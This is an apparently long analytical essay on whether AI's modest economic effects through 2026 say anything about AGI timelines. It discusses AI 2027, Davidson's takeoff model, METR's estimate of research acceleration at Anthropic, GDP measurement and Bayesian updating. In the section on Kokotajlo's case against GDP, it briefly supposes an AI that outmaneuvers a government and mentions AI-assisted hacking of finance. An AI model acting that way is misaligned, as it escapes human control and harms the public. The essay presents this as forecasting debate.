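Company approval processes can also delay the use of a capable system. Amodei said that a large company has to get a product through legal, security and compliance checks, and that its leaders must then explain the purchase to managers and plan how thousands of developers will use it. Start-ups and individual programmers adopt Claude Code many months before a large food company does, and differences in ability can't explain that gap because they all use the same model. Patel accepts that such obstacles cause "a slight slowdown", so he and Amodei disagree mainly about how much the obstacles matter.

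Liability is a further obstacle. A company is often responsible for its employees' mistakes too, but it hires people anyway because it has a fair idea of how often they err and can discipline or dismiss them. It knows much less about how a new model will fail. In medicine and some other fields, the law may also require a licensed person, however good the model is.

These obstacles are a less convincing explanation where nobody has to give permission. Patel runs a small business and has spent years trying to build AI tools for it. He told Amodei that he still hires people for text-only tasks, such as finding the best clips in an interview transcript. The models did "a seven-out-of-ten job", but he couldn't coach them to improve as he could an employee. He is only one employer, and a better tool might have helped, but neither compliance rules nor a lack of interest in AI was stopping him.

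### How the argument has fared in 2026

In December 2025 Patel wrote that models were getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". The first part has held up well, but the second now looks too pessimistic for programming, where AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best model also completes about 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, although it remembers nothing from one project to the next. So a good deal of paid work doesn't require learning on the job, at least when the client can put everything important in the brief. Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast, but its annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was still only about 0.1% of the $50 trillion that Patel says employers pay in wages each year.

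In other work, the missing abilities still seem to matter. Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work in the fall, and none met its standard for an employee. In November, Patel (2026) still argued in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the models' weak learning abilities limit their usefulness at work. He said that GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems, but "it can't be my video editor". His editors spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience.

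But Patel no longer thinks this means a long wait. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year he would have said this was at least most of a decade away. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build AGI. He changed his mind largely because models had solved major problems in mathematics without that ability, and he thinks much of AI research is similar.

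Patel kept his explanation for AI's limited usefulness at work but brought his forecast forward by years. The explanation implies a long timeline only if the missing abilities will take a long time to develop. His evidence about how long they will take came from mathematics and AI laboratories, not from data on jobs or productivity.

Others are more skeptical. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run AI across many chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a long record of research behind this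 view and also a commercial interest in it, because he cofounded a company to build agents that learn continuously from experience.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. So someone can expect models to gain new abilities quickly and still think that automating all work will take more than a decade.

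Byrnes thinks the missing part is more basic. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to discover, and that discovering it would lead to a new kind of AI. He expects AGI in about 5 to 25 years, but says it could easily fall outside that range. If he is right, better language models might never amount to AGI, and their economic effects would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the discovery could come while those effects were still small.

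## Scenarios in which AI research is automated before the economy changes

Some forecasters expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other businesses have changed how they work. The best-known version of this scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and argued in a 2020 essay that GDP is a poor guide to AI timelines.

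In the scenario, OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at programming and AI research. It has a large codebase to train them on, and a computer can quickly check whether code works. The company uses its best model internally for months before it sells anything similar. The model speeds up research, so the next one arrives sooner and speeds it up even more. OpenBrain reaches AGI while most offices are still adapting to older models.

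Very little of this would appear in national statistics. OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees. If they were as productive as the average worker and AI doubled their output, total output in an economy with 160 million workers would rise by about 0.002%. But OpenBrain needs enormous data centers, which investors and customers have to pay for, so the scenario still requires a large AI industry before AGI.

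Computing power also limits how much the AI workers can speed up research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments need scarce chips and each extra programmer adds less than the last. Historically, about half of AI progress has come from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power, so overall progress roughly doubles.

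### Jobs, markets and growth in AI 2027

| Date in the scenario | AI research | Jobs, markets and growth |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Algorithms improve 50% faster than without AI | AI companies' revenue has tripled in a year, and data center spending has doubled to $400 billion |
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain releases a cheaper model | AI has taken some jobs and created others; stocks are up 30% for the year; the job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil" |
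| January to May 2027 | Algorithms improve three, then four times as fast | OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, which delays job losses |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI | Hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped |
| October 2027 | AI does almost all AI research | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024; unemployment is up one percentage point in a year |
| December 2027 | AI far exceeds the best human researchers | GDP is "ballooning" |
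| 2028 | AI far exceeds humans in every field | GDP growth is "stratospheric", and people are losing their jobs |

*AI 2027* predicts a small effect on unemployment, which is still within its historical range three months after OpenBrain announces AGI. Economists still disagree about AI's effects at that point. The story gives no figure for productivity or GDP growth before then, so it allows for small effects on productivity but doesn't predict them.

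Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025, before most of the data on jobs and productivity through 2026 existed, so they could not have fitted the scenario to those data. They deserve some credit for that. But someone who thought AI would never matter much would also have predicted small effects in 2026, so the match is only weak evidence for the scenario.

The forecast for October 2027 is a much better test. If a third of jobs can be done remotely, AI would by then be doing about 8% of the jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment might rise by only one point if most of the people affected found other work, but a shift involving 8% of jobs should be obvious in payroll records. In this scenario, then, AGI has large effects on office work within months. If payroll records through the end of 2027 show no such effects, that will be evidence against the scenario's dates.

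### How the scenario compares with events

The predictions for late 2026 look reasonable so far, though some were almost certain to come true. It was safe to predict that AI would take some jobs and create others, and stocks can rise for many reasons. The prediction about junior software engineers was riskier. The ADP payroll records broadly support it, though AI may explain only part of the gap they show for young workers.

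Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the leading AI company reaches $55 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic passed that annual rate in the third quarter. Its revenue was only about 0.2% of American GDP, so an AI company can beat an aggressive sales forecast without visibly changing national economic statistics.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario, estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, and AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had assumed. Averaging across individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the main estimate to about 75%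 as more data came in. By August, the estimate was 70% to 90%.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved in both directions. At publication, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, and those dates moved later still during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches that milestone when the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

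*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave medians of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so even a forecaster with a fairly early median can be very uncertain. One of the three methods used AI companies' revenue and gave a similar date to the others. Revenue is economic evidence, but it measures what AI companies sell rather than how productive their customers become.

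Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that 2027 would bring an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team and no AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Their biggest reason was a METR study of research speed at Anthropic. They inferred an acceleration from it that even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance. They may be right to change their minds, but their model failed so badly within three months that there is little reason to trust precise new dates.

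### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a mathematical model of the transition to AGI in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. AI that can do every task needs more effective compute than AI that can do 20% of them. Measuring both the gap and the growth rate in factors of ten:

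length of takeoff = size of the gap / average growth in effective compute per year

If the gap in effective compute is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years. But AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks can also help design chips and improve training methods, which makes effective compute grow faster. If growth rose to a hundredfold a year after two years, takeoff would last three years. Davidson's median was about three years, and he gave roughly a one-in-four chance that takeoff would last less than one year.

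"Readily" means that a business could profitably give the task to AI after less than a year of engineering and reorganization. Takeoff therefore starts when AI could do 20% of tasks, even if few businesses use it for them. Suppose AI's abilities rise steadily during takeoff, and businesses use it only for what it could already do one or three years earlier. When AI becomes able to do every cognitive task, the share it actually does would be:

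| Length of takeoff | One-year lag | Three-year lag |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 20% | Less than 20% |
| 3 years | 73% | 20% |
| 10 years | 92% | 76% |

The economy would change enormously before AGI in a ten-year takeoff, even if new AI took three years to be widely adopted, but in a one-year takeoff AGI could arrive while the economy still looked fairly normal. An AI company can use its own model as soon as training finishes, so research could speed up long before other work does.

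Takeoff by this definition may not have started yet, since Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected only 14% of tasks in mid-2026. One would expect small effects before takeoff starts, whether it then lasts one year or ten.

Davidson has also built a simpler model that covers only software improvements. According to Lifland and colleagues, the model predicts that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans) is about a year away if software can keep improving itself ever faster without more chips.

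### The case for broad automation first

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will transform ordinary work before it can fully automate research.

Part of their argument is that an AI company, which needs income to buy more chips, can earn far more from automating ordinary jobs than from automating research. Research and development makes up about 3.5% of American GDP, while workers' pay makes up more than half.

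They also think research takes a wider range of skills than people assume. A medical scientist thinks of hypotheses but also handles samples, runs equipment and supervises staff. Even an AI researcher, who works mostly on a computer, has to choose projects, coordinate with colleagues and notice when a result looks wrong. An AI that could do all of this could probably also do a large share of other office jobs, so its effects should already be visible in the economy.

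Waiting for experiments also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose 60% of the time in a research project goes to waiting for experiments to run, and AI does everything else instantly. The project would then go only 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as fast. More AI researchers would not help unless they could choose better experiments or run them with less computing power. *AI 2027* also treats computing power as a bottleneck, so the disagreement is mainly about how far good research judgment can make up for a shortage of chips.

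How much we can infer about AGI timelines from small economic effects depends largely on which side of this dispute is right. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the economy should change a great deal before AGI, and the fact that it hasn't yet is evidence that AGI is not very close. If *AI 2027* is right, an ordinary-looking economy in 2026 is weak evidence about AGI in 2027.

Events since 2025 fit AI research being automated first better than they fit Erdil and Barnett's order. AI companies report much larger gains in their own work than most businesses do, and models have solved famous mathematical problems but can't run an office. However, mathematics is unusually easy research to automate because it needs no laboratory and usually few experiments. AI companies also still employ human researchers. Erdil and Barnett's claim is about replacing those researchers entirely, so a large speedup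 doesn't refute it.

The two later cofounded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation. Anthropic and OpenAI have an equally strong interest in people believing that their models are speeding up research.

### Research speed at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is accelerating AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. The details of the main estimate come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

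METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The part of the speedup that AI explains is then:

1 + 80% × (1.9 − 1) = about 1.7

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a stronger result than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which employees can't increase by working faster. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A simpler conversion gives a smaller lead. If half of progress comes from better algorithms, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times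 as fast. The scenario reaches that speed around January 2027, about two months after METR published its estimate.

Both leads could easily disappear under different assumptions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the overall pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. At 1.4, with the same 80% share, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.3. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

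The benchmarks also consist mostly of well-specified tasks with clear answers. Anthropic could be getting much faster at improving those scores without speeding up as much at teaching models to handle vague instructions or learn a job. The lack of these abilities seems to limit AI's usefulness in many offices, so rapid progress on the index need not produce rapid economic change.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on redacted evidence. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that research at Anthropic has accelerated, but much weaker evidence about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

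Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is, roughly, progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR, where Cotra works, separately considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Cotra did not work on that review or see the redacted evidence.

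### What staff estimates add

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff suggest even larger gains, but they measure individual productivity, not the pace of research. In August, Lifland and colleagues noted that the estimated speedup had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Staff may exaggerate the benefits, but if they do so by a similar amount each time, the rise is still some evidence of the direction and speed of change.

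METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

A claim that AI makes staff "four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee, without AI, could work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Its author thinks an effect that large is very unlikely, and would expect AGI much sooner if he came to believe in it. Staff could instead mean only their coding, which is just part of their work.

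These differences matter because some forecasts start from the present speedup. Lifland and colleagues assume that the speedup minus one doubles at regular intervals until coding is automated:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(speedup needed − 1) / (speedup now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians in August were a speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20. Changing only the present speedup gives very different dates:

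| Present speedup in coding | Months remaining | Automated coder |
|---|---:|---|
| 1.04, the low estimate from METR's second trial | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4, the Anthropic staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |

METR thinks its second trial understated the gain, so the first row is probably too pessimistic. Even so, the range shows that forecasters could disagree by more than two years just because nobody has measured the present speedup well. The formula also assumes that growth will continue at the same rate until AI can do all the coding, and no survey can establish that it will.

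### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of evidence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next)

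A common way to express the loss is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A model that always gives the correct next fragment a 50% probability has a perplexity of 2. At 80%, its perplexity is 1.25.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. At those rates, six months in 2026 brought as much improvement as the previous three and a half years. The acceleration is striking because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

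OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but the record does not show that AI was the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. It may then have fixed the problems, applied two years of human research at once and used computing power it previously could not use well. One of the company's leaders had described a model from around March, about when the trend changed, as the product of two years of research.

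Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into more useful models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Better reinforcement learning could therefore make a model much more useful without reducing its pretraining loss.

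Broader measures do not show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use many word fragments to work out an answer. Perplexity tests one prediction at a time, but a model solving a problem may write thousands of fragments.

The next year of data should help distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI was mostly catching up after two bad years, improvement should slow once it has used up the accumulated research and spare computing power. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the loss could keep falling quickly through 2027, even if growth in computing power slows.

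## Whether economic impact is a valid test of progress toward AGI

In scenarios such as *AI 2027*, national economic data could look fairly ordinary until shortly before AGI. But there are good reasons to judge AI by its economic impact, and how well the test works depends on which measure is used.

### Why money might be a good test

Most definitions of AGI, including those of OpenAI and the Forecasting Research Institute, refer to paid work, so what customers will pay for AI to do is fairly direct evidence of how close AGI is.

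Revenue is also harder to game than a benchmark. A company can train a model on problems that resemble a test, and the score will rise even if the model gets no better at anything else. It is much harder to persuade an accounting firm to keep paying for a model that makes its staff slower. The firm's daily work also tests abilities that most benchmarks leave out, such as remembering what a client said last month. Patel relied on this kind of evidence when he argued that companies would be adopting AI workers in large numbers if the models were as capable as employees.

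Forecasters with short timelines use economic evidence too. In August, Lifland and colleagues compared the leading AI developer's revenue with Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

future revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

They expect revenue growth to slow from about tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. Revenue also depends on things other than AI's ability, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. The weakest step in their method is guessing how much revenue an AI company would have when AI could do all its coding.

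AI's economic impact looks much less disappointing in revenue than in productivity statistics. Matthews writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, and that their errors were mostly underestimates of AI companies' revenue.

Extrapolating from the share of work that AI does is also risky. The estimates by Korinek and colleagues imply that AI did about 1.4% of work in mid-2026. If that share keeps growing by the same number of percentage points a year as it has since ChatGPT's release, it would reach 100% in about 250 years, but if it doubles every year, it would take only about six. Even Erdil and Besiroglu, who have long timelines, reject the slower extrapolation in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They prefer to ask how many major abilities AI still needs and how many it has gained over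 the past 10 to 15 years.

### Definitions based on growth

Some AI researchers have defined advanced AI by its effect on economic growth. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Growth is now about 3% a year, so it would rise to about 30%. The definition doesn't require businesses to have adopted the software yet, so transformative AI could exist while growth was still 3%.

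Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth to define how suddenly AI would transform the world. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than the industrial revolution did.

A discussion of the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI does the same work as people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table adds 3% annual growth in human output and sets human output in year 0 to 100.

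| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 4% |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output more than doubles between years 0 and 4, and then doubles again in year 5, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Yet growth in year 0 is only about one percentage point above normal, which economists could easily miss. Small effects are therefore compatible with a slow takeoff until about five years before output first doubles in a year. After that, the effects should quickly become obvious. The example favors fast growth because it assumes AI can replace people in everything, and bottlenecks would slow that growth.

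### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected to both definitions. He was responding partly to people who said transformative AI must be more than five years away because it would otherwise already be raising growth. He thought this reversed cause and effect, because growth comes after AI gains the necessary abilities. Using GDP to predict AI is then like using temperature trends to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

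His main concern was the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The AI abilities that cause this might differ from those that raise growth, and could take more or less time to have their effect. Suppose that AI becomes able to run most businesses in 2029, but takes four years to spread through the economy. In 2030 another AI becomes able to outmaneuver a government, and does so within a year. The point of no return then comes in 2031, two years before growth accelerates.

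Kokotajlo suggested several ways this could happen. An AI that cost $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but it could be worth the price as a political strategist. Governments might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. Better research tools could also help build even better ones so quickly that dangerous AI arrived before businesses made much use of the earlier tools.

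The economist Jones argues that bottlenecks delay AI's benefits but may make its risks arrive sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one important link in a system. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system even if it had added little to economic growth.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonization. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still roughly followed its ancient trend. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. Conquest could also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

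The European conquests are good evidence that power can shift before growth does, but they have little bearing on when AGI will arrive. They relied mainly on ships, weapons, alliances and disease, not on an early version of the technology that later raised growth. The point of no return also differs from AGI, since an AI might be dangerous without being able to do most paid work. Kokotajlo's argument about delays applies to AGI timelines, but much of the rest of his case concerns when AI becomes dangerous.

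Kokotajlo claimed only that GDP is a noisy guide. He called the historical comparison far from perfect and said that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or years later. In a later review of the essay, he stood by it but reported that Christiano was still unconvinced. Christiano expected AI companies to develop products much faster than earlier industries had, giving each generation of AI time to raise growth before a much better one replaced it. So far, coding agents have spread about that quickly, but most other businesses have changed much more slowly.

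### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano debated takeoff in 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Yudkowsky had argued about a similar question in 2008 with Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution to take decades or centuries.

Christiano expected AI that could grow the economy by 50% a year to arrive some years before AI that could grow it by 100%, so the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that earlier AI had already changed a great deal. Yudkowsky thought the economy might look fairly normal until very late, partly because regulations could keep AI out of much of the economy until it was powerful enough to get around them.

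Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet on economic growth. Christiano offered a 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would produce four consecutive years of world economic growth above 10%. But Yudkowsky was unlikely to win such a bet unless the world was about to end, and he would then have little use for the winnings.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made predictions about mathematics instead. They estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. Christiano put it below 8% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

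Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, roughly the opposite of a slow one, from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He thought a loss would suggest that engineering effort and social factors mattered more than smooth improvement from larger models.

Yudkowsky has since said he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a "village idiot" to seeming like Einstein. Language models spent several years between those levels, which fits Christiano's view of gradual improvement better than Yudkowsky's.

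People who follow the debate disagree about whose economic predictions have been better. Some point out that very capable AI is on sale to everyone and the world still looks much the same, as Yudkowsky expected. Others reply that he would have predicted much lower revenue for AI companies. Both points are reasonable, but neither settles the original disagreement, because world output hasn't doubled in four years or in one. The lack of economic transformation so far is mainly evidence against the combined view that AGI will arrive within a few years and that AI will transform the economy well before then. Someone who held both views in 2021 can now expect either AGI to arrive later or the change to be more sudden.

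### How falling prices affect GDP

Real GDP, which adjusts for inflation, can rise surprisingly little when AI makes something almost free. Suppose a town spends $10 a day on translations and $90 on nursing. AI cuts the price of a translation by 99%, and the town buys 20 times as many. Nursing doesn't change. The growth in the town's output depends on the prices that statisticians use:

| Prices | Growth in output |
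|---|---:|
| Prices before AI | 190% |
| Prices updated gradually as AI spreads | 17% |
| Prices after AI | 2% |

American statisticians update prices regularly, so if the change took many years, the official figure would be close to 17%. As translations get cheaper, their share of spending shrinks, and further increases in the number of translations add less to measured growth. Growth can therefore stay fairly smooth even as AI transforms one industry after another.

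The official figure can still be right, because people usually value the twentieth translation less than the first, and valuing output at old prices can exaggerate progress enormously. At early-1970s prices, the transistors in a modern phone would be worth millions of dollars.

GDP also combines everything into one number, so it can miss a large change in one kind of work. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out that GDP did not reveal computers replacing typists. A count of typists would have, so it is worth looking at employment in particular occupations as well as at national output. Falling prices might cause GDP to understate a transformation, but they don't explain why payroll records don't yet show one.

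### How much small effects should change a forecast

The size of a reasonable change depends on how likely small effects were under each kind of timeline:

new odds of a short timeline = old odds × chance of small effects if short / chance of small effects if long

Suppose someone considers only two possibilities, a short timeline and a long one, and thinks they are equally likely. She thinks small effects by 2026 had a 70% chance if the timeline is short and a 90% chance if it is long. After seeing small effects, her odds are 0.7 to 0.9, so her probability of a short timeline falls from 50% to about 44%. If she had thought small effects had only a 30% chance under a short timeline, it would fall to 25%.

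The table keeps the chance under long timelines at 90% and changes the other two numbers. All of these figures are illustrative.

| Chance of small effects if the timeline is short | Starting at 20% short | Starting at 50% short | Starting at 80% short |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 16% | 44% | 76% |
| 30% | 8% | 25% | 57% |

People disagree mostly about the numbers in the left column. Those who expect automated AI research to come first would choose a number near 90%, and those who expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs first would choose a much lower one. Both groups would agree that small effects were likely if AGI is decades away.

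When a person is also unsure which kind of short timeline to expect, small measured effects can change her view of how AGI would arrive soon more than her view of whether it will. Suppose she gives a 25% chance to AGI arriving soon through automated research, a 25% chance to it arriving soon after broad automation of other work, and a 50% chance to a long timeline. If the chances of small effects in these three cases are 90%, 30% and 90%, seeing small effects lowers her total probability of a short timeline only from 50% to 40%, but automated research now accounts for three-quarters of that probability instead of half.

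She should choose these numbers as she would have before seeing the data, because in 2026 it is easy to decide that small effects were always to be expected. She can check them by asking what she would have concluded from a boom. If a small effect had a 70% chance under a short timeline and a 90% chance under a long one, a large effect had chances of 30% and 10%, so seeing one would have raised her probability of a short timeline from 50% to 75%. Someone who would have treated a boom as evidence for short timelines has to treat its absence as at least slight evidence against them.

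A small or large economic effect supports one view of AGI timelines over a rival only if that view makes the effect more likely than the rival does. So people with short or long timelines can't count small effects in their favor just because their scenario allowed for them.

Danish tax records, American surveys and national productivity statistics partly measure the same slow change, so studies based on them are not independent evidence. It would therefore also be a mistake to repeat the calculation for every study that finds a small effect. Doing so five times with the 70% and 90% figures would reduce a 50% probability of a short timeline to 22%.

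Evidence about AI's abilities can easily outweigh the modest update from small economic effects. Christiano planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% if an AI won a gold medal, which would double the odds. In the example with 70% and 90%, small economic effects reduce the odds by only 22%. Mathematics may be a misleading guide to other work, but anyone who updates on the economy should also update on results like the gold medal.

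### When the economic paths would separate

The small effects so far fit all three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, but the scenarios lead to very different economies by the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
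| Labor's share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The extreme and modest scenarios would be easy to tell apart by 2030, but it would be useful to know sooner which is happening. The next table shows the share of work done with AI at the start of each year under each scenario. The figures are roughly interpolated between the scenarios' common starting point in mid-2026 and their 2030 values, assuming constant percentage growth.

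| Start of | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| 2029 | 3.0% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Surveys of AI use might distinguish the extreme path from the modest one by early 2028, but national productivity figures would probably take longer. On this interpolation, the extreme path would add roughly 1 percentage point to productivity growth in 2027 and more than 3 points in 2028. An effect needs to be about 3 points to stand out in a single year, so the figures might not distinguish the two paths until early 2029. The substantial path would take even longer to confirm. Korinek and colleagues are slightly more optimistic and think the economy's path may become clearer within a year or two.

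Even then, the data might not settle when AGI will arrive. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some ways AI research could speed itself up. Korinek and colleagues say it can't produce an explosive acceleration driven by research, and that its estimates of AI's effect on innovation are probably too low. If the economy is still on the modest path in 2028, that will be good evidence against broad automation by 2030, but much weaker evidence against AI companies automating their own research by then.

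Their survey of 10,980 American adults also found that people can expect very capable AI without expecting an equally large economic impact. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight cognitive tasks by 2030, close to the ability assumed in the extreme scenario. But respondents expected much less use and smaller time savings than that scenario assumes. When the researchers put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, about the same as in the substantial scenario.

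### What forecasters expect

Economists also expect fairly moderate growth from very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with the 2% typical of government and private medium-term forecasts.

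Karger and colleagues also asked experts about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In that scenario, the experts expected economic growth of around 4% a year. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

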